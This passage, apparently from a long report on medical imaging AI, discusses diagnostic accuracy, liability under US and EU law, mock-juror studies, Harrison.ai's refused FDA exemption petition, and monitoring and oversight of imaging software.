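Newer results are more mixed. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the program on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of the patients, and the program could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. Among the rest, it rated the disease more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. The German version gives four grades, so some of these disagreements, such as "mild" instead of "none", would not have led to a referral under the American rule.

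The hospital also used the program differently from the American trial, in which operators could retake photographs and about 24% of participants needed drops to widen their pupils before the program could give a result. The German researchers allowed neither retakes nor drops, included children, and used a second make of camera. Their study therefore mainly shows what can happen when clinics depart from the American instructions.

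Imaging failed most often in patients who badly needed a result. Staff could not obtain images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would send many of its sickest patients home without a referral, and the maker could fairly argue that its instructions required one.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* found that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 95.9% but a specificity of 68.5%, and fewer than half of its positive results were correct. A Dutch comparison in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* put its sensitivity at 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another. In court, whether the program made a mistake could depend on which scale is used.

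For many patients, the alternative to the program is no examination. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. All those offered autonomous AI at their diabetes visit completed the examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. Of those with abnormal AI results, 64% then saw an eye specialist. Among adults, the program would flag 87 out of every 100 with more than mild retinopathy, and if they followed up at the same rate, about 56 would see a specialist. So more people may go untreated because they don't attend the next appointment than because the program missed their disease.

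### Accepting liability by contract

A brochure from the maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". Abràmoff gives his reasons in Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*. He argues that doctors are rightly liable for their own decisions, but that a primary care doctor who uses his system has outsourced this decision to the software. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, which cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the program, calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

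A promise about the algorithm's performance covers a wrong answer on a good photograph. It would not obviously cover a nurse who forgot to pass on a referral, or a clinic that tested someone who already had retinopathy. The promise is also a contract between the company and the clinic, so it cannot stop a patient from suing the clinic. It mainly determines whether the company or the clinic pays in the end. Saenz, Harned, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. If a court awarded the patient more than the cap, the clinic could have to pay the rest.

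In American radiology, the doctor is usually liable. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology explains in Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) that a licensed physician must approve the software's findings, so the radiologist is liable rather than the technology company. Mitchell Katz's proposal to let software clear normal mammograms in New York would remove that approval. Before adopting it, his hospitals would need to decide who is liable for cancers the software misses.

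### Negligence, defective products and the clinic's own duties

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone to whom one owes a duty of care. In a medical case, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove negligence, because competent doctors also make mistakes. A patient cannot sue a program for negligence, but she can sue the company that built it. Saenz and colleagues give the example of a developer that tested its system on the same images used to train it, which would make the system look more accurate than it was.

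Product liability concerns whether a product was defective. In the European Union, a patient who proves that a defective product injured her does not also have to prove that anyone was careless. American rules vary by state.

A clinic is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent as an organisation, for example by buying a program unsuited to its patients or by ignoring signs that the program has started to fail.

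### The revised European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by an official correction in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The most useful changes for patients concern evidence. Once a patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety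 rules meant to prevent her kind of injury.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The patient then only needs to show that the defect or link is likely. This will help patients more in countries whose courts normally demand near certainty than in those where "more likely than not" is already enough. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

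Makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. They can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. This rule matters for image-reading programs because makers update them often.

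All this applies to makers, importers and others in the supply chain. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, including claims against its users. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Patients suing a hospital or a doctor therefore still depend on national law.

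### A missed lung cancer

Suppose a 61-year-old smoker in an EU country has had a cough for two months. Her family doctor sends her for a chest X-ray at a clinic where software issues normal reports without a human reader, as ChestLink can. The clinic installed the software after the new directive took effect. The software reports her X-ray as normal. Fourteen months later, a CT scan finds lung cancer that has spread, and a small nodule turns out to be visible on the old X-ray. The clinic had named one of its radiologists to supervise the software. The radiologist re-reads 5% of the X-rays it clears, but she did not re-read this one.

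No matter whom the patient sues, she has to show that the delay harmed her. If treatment at the time of the X-ray would have given her a 60% chance of survival and she now has 20%, she can argue that she would probably have survived. If earlier treatment would have given her only a 40% chance, she would probably have died anyway, and many courts would reject a claim for her death. Other courts compensate patients for a lost chance. She may also have a claim if the delay meant she needed harsher treatment.

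A claim against the maker is difficult because one miss does not prove a defect. If the company promised to catch 99% of abnormal X-rays, missing one in 100 is consistent with that promise. The patient needs evidence about other cases. The maker's own tests might show that the program missed 3% of nodules like hers on most X-ray machines but 30% on the model that the clinic used. A court could well find that unsafe, and it would presume that the defect caused the late cancer diagnosis, because such harm is typical of such a defect. Showing that a newer version finds her nodule would not be enough, because under the directive a better product does not by itself make the older one defective.

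Suing the software's maker could be harder than suing a radiologist. If a person had read the X-ray, the patient's expert could look at that one image and testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. The directive leaves courts to decide whether patients are entitled to expect the same of software. If they decide so, this testimony would help against the maker too.

To hold the clinic liable, she must show that a careful clinic would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the miss. For example, the maker may have approved the program only for people without symptoms, or the clinic may have upgraded its X-ray machine without retesting the software. A clinic that followed the instructions and monitored the results might owe her nothing. But if it substantially modified the program without the maker's consent, for example by retraining it on local images,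 it could count as a manufacturer under the directive.

The supervising radiologist never saw the image, so the patient cannot accuse her of misreading it. The patient would have to show that the radiologist supervised the program carelessly and that better supervision would have saved the patient. Even if the radiologist skipped her checks altogether, there was only a 5% chance that doing them would have included this X-ray. The claim would be realistic if earlier checks had revealed similar misses and the radiologist had told nobody. The claim would also be different if the radiologist had signed the report herself, because she would then be answerable as its reader, however briefly she had looked at the image.

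The referring doctor may be liable if a competent colleague would have ordered a CT scan despite the normal report. A smoker's persistent cough might justify one, and weight loss would strengthen the case. Saenz and colleagues cite a legal analysis of eight situations in which a doctor uses autonomous AI. It found a risk of liability in only two: ignoring correct advice that matches standard care, and following wrong advice that departs from it. Relying on the normal report here could be the second. But simulated jurors often excused doctors in that position, and Saenz and colleagues expect courts to favour those who follow well-tested systems.

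For every claim, the patient needs the original X-ray file and her later scans. The other records differ.

| Claim against | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Maker | The program's version, threshold and score for her X-ray; test results by nodule size and machine; complaints from other clinics; history of updates |
| Clinic | The maker's instructions; local tests; dates of changes to the machine or the threshold; monitoring results |
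| Supervising radiologist | Her written duties and the hours allowed for them; the X-rays she re-read; any warnings she gave |
| Referring doctor | Notes on symptoms and smoking; the X-ray request; the report as it arrived, including whether it named software as the reader; advice about follow-up |

The clinic must save the score and software version when it produces the report, because a later version may give a different result. It should also keep these records for a long time, because the patient has three years to sue under the directive once she knows of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

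If the program was defective and the referring doctor was also careless, the maker cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the doctor. A cap in the maker's contract with the clinic cannot limit her claim either. But the program may have met every reasonable expectation, and everyone involved may have done their job properly. She would then have a missed cancer and nobody to sue successfully. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* discusses this problem as an "accountability gap". Patients of careful radiologists can also end up without compensation, but they can at least ask the person who read the image what happened.

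### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how software might affect jurors' verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

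The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the software had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rate. Brown reports these results for the brain bleed.

| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The software also missed the bleed | 50% |
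| The software also missed it, and its error rate for negative results | About 33% |
| The software found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each version. When the radiologist disagreed with software that was right, the share of participants siding with the patient was nearly 20 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI is always right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. When both the radiologist and the software have missed the bleed, jurors who hear that the software's negative results are rarely wrong may conclude that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

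In a follow-up study, the radiologist again overlooked the bleed, although the software had flagged the scan. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who reviewed the scan only once, after the software had flagged it, while 53% blamed one who reviewed it twice. Radiologists who record their own reading before they see the software's may therefore gain some legal protection as well as independence, but they would give up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

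Real juries hear witnesses and argue with each other, so these percentages won't predict actual verdicts. But they suggest that a radiologist who is unsure about a flag is legally safer accepting it, even if that means an unnecessary scan for the patient. They also suggest that when the software finds nothing, the radiologist has little legal reason to search harder for what it may have missed, because agreeing with it doesn't carry the legal risk that rejecting a flag does.

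### The supervisor in name only

Hospitals could try to avoid an accountability gap by having a doctor sign whatever the software reports. But she might then take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act* shows how such a role could arise. Khashayar Rafat Zand, a Canadian radiologist who favours autonomous reading, imagines software checking the chest X-rays of 25,000 visa applicants a year. At first, radiologists glance at every normal image for $8, instead of the usual $10. By the third year, normal images need only an "institutional sign-off", and the fee for human review falls to 50 cents, which pays for three seconds of work if a $10 reading takes a minute.

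A radiologist who signed 10,000 of the program's X-ray reports at 50 cents each would earn $5,000, and her signature would be on every report that missed a diagnosis. If she spent three seconds on each X-ray, her signature would add very little safety, because nobody can read an X-ray properly in that time. Signing could still make her easier to sue than the company that made the program.

One argument for holding a doctor accountable is that patients need a person who has to answer to them. A doctor can explain what happened and start an investigation, and she can lose her licence if she hides a mistake. A software company may be abroad or bankrupt by the time a cancer appears. A doctor whose name is on the reports also has a strong reason to demand good monitoring.

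*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints policies of the American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation. The policies call for a qualified physician, with few exceptions, to be able to intervene in or override an AI system's medical decisions. They also state that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses, and that doctors should not be liable for a technology's performance if they had no reason to doubt its quality. This arrangement suits doctors, who would keep their role and lose much of the risk, but it is still reasonable when the developer controls the program and the doctor cannot check its answers.

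Whether a named supervisor protects patients depends on what she can do. If she can see the program's error reports, has paid time to re-read images and can switch the program off without asking a manager, it is fair to hold her responsible for using those powers badly. If she can only sign, the clinic should be responsible for the arrangement, since it decided how much time she would have. Abràmoff's eye program has no nominal reader. The company is responsible for the diagnosis, and the primary care doctor is responsible for acting on it. A radiology department could divide responsibility the same way if the company had enough insurance to pay for a missed cancer years later.

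## The petition to exempt imaging software from United States premarket review

Premarket review, in which a regulator examines a device before it goes on sale, is meant to prevent some missed diagnoses. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind the Annalise chest X-ray program, asked the FDA to drop this review for many new imaging programs. Under its proposal, companies with one cleared product would instead monitor their later products in use. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026.

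### What Harrison.ai proposed

American law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need, and the software in the petition belongs to the middle one, class II. Before selling such a device, a company normally sends the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the law, and waits for the agency to find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to the FDA's notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025), the agency can exempt a type of class II device if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness.

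The consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition on behalf of Harrison.ai. The petition covered software that marks suspicious areas, helps diagnose them, or does both, as well as triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent images. These programs assist a human reader, so the petition did not cover autonomous ones such as ChestLink.

A company with one cleared triage product could have launched other triage products without a 510(k). A company with a cleared product of any of the other three types could have launched products of all three types without one. A company with a cleared program for finding broken ribs could therefore have sold one for judging breast tumours.

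In return, companies would have accepted new duties, which the American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body of American radiologists, listed in its comments to the FDA. Each company would have had to monitor its software's performance in use, let clinics export the results, and show the instructions on screen. It could have supplied only sites that trained their staff on the product, and the main users would have needed the skill to read the images without it.

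The FDA took comments until 27 February 2026. The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days. Counting from late October, that deadline would have been around 20 April.

### The company's case and the radiologists' replies

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients go without software that patients elsewhere already have. In *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Carey reports the company's claim that manufacturers often seek clearance for only a small part of what their products can do. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the refusal, Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The company has nine clearances covering 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. At that rate, it would need about 70 clearances to cover 100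 findings, and it wants to offer a program that checks for more than 100 at once.

The complaint has some merit for a product that broad. But Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so the existing route is still open. Also, the number of findings on a program's list doesn't show how well it detects each of them.

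RSNA (2026) opposed the petition. It argued that a company's success with one product is poor evidence about the next, since a program's performance depends on its training data, the patients, the type of scan and how a clinic uses it. It also warned that imaging software can fail without anyone noticing, because its output looks the same when it misses a tumour as when it correctly finds nothing.

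RSNA agreed with Harrison.ai that the present rules suit devices that never change. Many programs have to stay "locked" after clearance, which can prevent a company from correcting one that has begun to perform badly. RSNA proposed making updates easier under supervision while keeping the review of new products.

The American College of Radiology took no clear side. It asked for stricter conditions if the FDA granted the petition, starting with a closer match between the old product and the new one. For example, clearance for a program that reads flat chest X-rays should not lead to an exemption for one that reads three-dimensional CT scans, though experience with chest CT might reasonably carry over to abdominal CT. The College feared that without such limits, companies would seek an easy clearance mainly to gain exemptions for riskier products.

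It also raised concerns about cost. With less FDA review, clinics would have to do more of the checking themselves, and American insurers do not pay separately for that work. A large hospital might manage, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Clinics would also lose the FDA's published summaries of each 510(k), which are the public's main source of information on how these products performed in testing.

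### Why the FDA refused

Before exempting a device, the FDA must by law consider several factors, including whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe before that change harmed anyone. Harrison.ai claimed that radiologists would notice, because they look at the images themselves.

Carey reports that the FDA rejected this argument because doctors may not yet know whether the patient has the disease when they read the image. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct flag from a false one. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's position more strongly than its own example does. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers the program had missed when they used it than when they read alone. Harrison.ai relied on radiologists to catch the software's errors, but using the software made them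 less likely to do so. The company's claim is more reasonable for a collapsed lung, which a radiologist can usually confirm once the software has marked it.

The agency also did not accept that one clearance shows that a company is competent at the next task. It had looked at several years of 510(k) applications for one category of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every one on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market.

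Harrison.ai cites the same statistic as evidence that the FDA expects too much. The result is strange on either reading, because experienced companies should know what the agency wants. A hold is a request for more information, so the number of holds does not measure how many programs had faults. The FDA could settle the argument by publishing how many companies with holds only had to supply missing paperwork, and how many changed the software or dropped a claim because the software had failed a test.

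The petition also let each company decide how much monitoring its product needed and included no procedure for the FDA to assess the company's plan. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, Harrison.ai believed that the FDA already had the power to grant the exemption, but the agency replied that it could not legally do so.

Alex Azar, the health secretary in the first Trump administration, had proposed a similar exemption just before leaving office. It would have covered as many as 83 types of class II device, including imaging software. The Biden administration rejected the plan, according to Health Imaging's *HHS rejects proposal weakening AI oversight that radvocates labeled ‘extraordinarily concerning’*.

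### Testing software alone or with its readers

Since the refusal, Harrison.ai has objected to the kind of evidence the FDA requires, especially studies in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. These studies are slow and expensive, and the company would rather test the software alone against known diagnoses. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion, arguing that qualified radiologists can judge the output for themselves.

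Testing the software alone is a good way to find which diseases it misses, and the test can include far more images than any group of radiologists could read. But it would not have predicted that arbitrators in London would dismiss most of the many additional cancers that Google's program flagged, or shown that readers search less carefully with a program than without one. A sensible compromise would be to test the software alone on each finding, then run one study with readers on a smaller set of cases that includes many of the software's mistakes.

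### Change control plans

The FDA suggested that a predetermined change control plan could give companies part of what Harrison.ai wanted. In the plan, a company describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result each must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan along with the product, the company can release updates that meet the plan's terms without filing another 510(k).

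Suppose the maker of a mammography program knows that a new model of X-ray machine is coming. Its plan might commit the company to adjusting the program for the new machine and testing the new version on images of 200 women with cancer and 2,000 without. The company could release the new version if sensitivity stayed the same and the recall rate rose by no more than one percentage point. If the new version failed the test, clinics would keep the old one and could not use it with the new machine.

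Such a plan, if it required only an overall improvement, would have allowed the newer version of Transpara, even though it did no better than the older one on interval cancers. Companies should therefore have to set separate targets for the types of tumour, patient and machine on which their software is weakest.

In June 2026 the FDA created a device category with such plans in its name (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026). RSNA wants the FDA to make the plans compulsory and to let radiologists propose changes to them. It also wants clinics to have long-term access to old versions of a program so they can investigate when an update changes the results.

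The plans don't solve Harrison.ai's main problem, because they help a company improve a product that the FDA has already cleared, while Harrison.ai wants to add dozens of findings that the agency has never reviewed. This limit is reasonable, since detecting a new disease is a new task that can fail in its own ways.

### Whether monitoring could replace the review

If a program is supposed to catch 90% of cases of a rare lung disease but catches only 60%, the company can discover this before launch, without harming any patient, by testing it on 50 archived X-rays of the disease. The program will miss about 20 instead of the expected five.

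Now suppose the company launches it untested in 100 hospitals that each take 50,000 chest X-rays a year. If one X-ray in 10,000 shows the disease, the hospitals together will see 50 cases in about five weeks. If they pool their results and soon learn each patient's true diagnosis, they can find the fault almost as fast as a premarket test would. But by then the software will have missed the disease in about 20 real patients, and the radiologist will miss it in some of them too. A single hospital would see only five cases a year and need ten years to collect the same evidence.

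Learning the true diagnosis is the harder requirement. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. A language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares them with the output of the imaging software. Hospitals can look into cases where the two differ and compare their figures with national ones. This is quick and inexpensive, and it should reveal when a program's output suddenly starts to differ from radiologists' reports.

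It can also make a program look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, the software and the radiologist each miss 200, including 104 that both miss. The software flags 704 of the 800 cancers that the radiologist reports, so its sensitivity appears to be 88% when it is 80%. The 104 cancers that both missed look like correct negatives, and the 96 that only the software found look like false alarms.

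Automation bias makes this worse. The software's apparent sensitivity rises to 94% if the radiologist copies its result on half of the cases, and to 100% if she copies it on all of them. The software is no more accurate than before, and patients have lost their second opinion. A registry of this kind should therefore include some images that radiologists read without seeing the software's output, and it should add later diagnoses when they become known. The College's list of conditions for Assess-AI consists mostly of conditions such as bleeding in the brain and blood clots in the lungs. It does not include breast cancer or lung cancer, where a miss can stay hidden for years.

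Premarket tests have gaps of their own, which monitoring can fill.

| Fault | Test before launch | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a rare disease | Finds it if the company collects enough archived cases | Finds it slowly unless many hospitals pool their results |
| Misses the same tumours as radiologists | Finds it if biopsies or follow-up supply the true diagnosis | Usually counts it as agreement |
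| Fails on one make of machine | Finds it only if the test includes that machine | Can find it by comparing machines |
| Changes after a machine upgrade | Cannot find it | Can find a large change within weeks |
| Makes readers less careful | Finds it only in a study with readers | Finds it only if some readings take place without the software |

Harrison.ai was right that products need monitoring after launch. Aberdeen is the best argument for it, because nobody who reviewed Mia beforehand could have known how a later upgrade to the mammography machines would affect it. Because the petition was refused, the monitoring duties that Harrison.ai offered will not take effect, but the FDA could still impose them on cleared products while keeping premarket review.

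### Why so few errors reach the regulator

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when one of their devices may have caused a death or serious injury, and hospitals have a narrower duty to report. The reports go into a database called MAUDE. Reporting works fairly well for faults that people can see. Al-Faruque's column on the refusal also lists that week's product recalls, including one for syringes with a part that could unwind and come loose and another for a wound gel contaminated with bacteria.

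A wrong reading by the software rarely leads to a report to the FDA. The American College of Radiology explains that a radiologist who disagrees with the software writes her own conclusion and moves on to the next patient. Reporting the disagreement would interrupt her work, and she usually has no reason to think it is serious. In the American lung-clot data, the radiologist and the program disagreed on about 33 scans per 1,000. A hospital performing 5,000 such scans a year would have about three disagreements a week, and nobody would expect it to report each one to the FDA.

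If both have missed the clot, nobody will notice a disagreement. The patient may return a week later, very ill, and a new scan may reveal it. Before anyone reports the software, someone has to go back to the first scan, see that the clot was visible, find out that a program had cleared the scan, and decide that the program contributed to the harm. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, and a sudden rise may only mean that one hospital has started looking for these errors.

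The College proposed a separate channel for clinics and registries to report performance problems directly to the FDA, and random audits of manufacturers' monitoring. RSNA also wants manufacturers and users to report these problems. Routine disagreements would be more useful as monthly totals than as single reports, because a doubling in one product's total would stand out even if each case seemed minor.

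### What American radiologists now expect of a clinic

In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved guidance on AI for imaging clinics, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). By the College's usual timetable, it took effect on 1 October. According to the text put to the vote, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a clinic should have a group that oversees its AI, including at least one imaging physician, and should list every program it uses with its installed version.

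Before using a program, the clinic should set targets and test the program against them on the clinic's own images, from a range of machines. Once the program is in use, the clinic should watch for declining performance, log how often radiologists accept or overrule the results, and compare its results with those in a registry. It should also decide who may switch the program off, and check whether any harm to a patient needs reporting to the FDA.

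These precautions are sensible, and several would have helped in the cases already described. A clinic that tested iCAD's program separately on its Philips machine could have discovered that the program missed cancers before relying on it. But a log of acceptances has the same weakness as the registry. When the radiologists using the lung-clot program began to reject fewer of its positive readings, a log would have recorded the change but not the reason.

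The guidance recommends that only physicians who could do the same work unaided use imaging AI, and that clinics not send out or store its results until such a physician has included them in a report. Letting software clear normal X-rays by itself would conflict with this. The College describes the guidance as educational and not as a legal standard, so a clinic can depart from it. The guidance also holds clinics and their physicians ultimately responsible for care that involves AI, which is hard to reconcile with the College's complaint to the FDA that small practices lack the resources to check the software properly. The guidance allows clinics to share staff or rely on regional help, which for many will be the only realistic way to comply.

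### The rules in the European Union

Harrison.ai cited Europe as a place where patients get broader software sooner, but the EU has premarket review too. Before it can carry the CE mark, diagnostic software normally needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. The manufacturer must then monitor the product and report serious incidents. Europe's example may support a different standard of evidence, but not launching new products without outside review.

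The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds further duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must design the software to log its operation automatically and to let people oversee it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. Hospitals must monitor the software, report serious incidents to the manufacturer, and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. These duties do not require a person to look at every image.

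Hospitals must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is short for cancer screening, where a missed tumour may not be discovered for two or three years. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could no longer check the software's output for most interval cancers.

These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed it by a year. The law set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for hiring staff. Until August 2028, European hospitals that use imaging software have to rely mainly on the medical device rules and their own national law.

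### A similar exchange for generative software

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, such as programs that draft whole radiology reports. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Less than five months earlier, it had refused a similar proposal from Harrison.ai to replace premarket review with monitoring.

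The FDA would still review generative AI devices under an approach it is considering, which Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. The agency would examine them somewhat as medical boards examine doctors, first testing knowledge and safe behaviour and then checking performance on clinical cases. It would ask for more evidence where a program acts more independently or its errors could do more harm. The FDA would also decide how much uncertainty to accept, whereas Harrison.ai's plan would leave that decision to companies.

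Still, the difficulty it pointed out in April is greater here. A program that writes free text can make more kinds of errors than one that marks a nodule. Monitoring that compares the draft reports with the radiologist's final versions will mostly count her edits, so if she leaves in a detail the program invented, the comparison will show agreement.

The paper creates no new requirements, and the FDA plans to issue formal guidance later, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Meanwhile, companies are bringing such products to the agency. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its report-drafting software had joined a programme that helps companies develop promising devices and get them through review. Joining the programme does not allow the company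 to sell the software.
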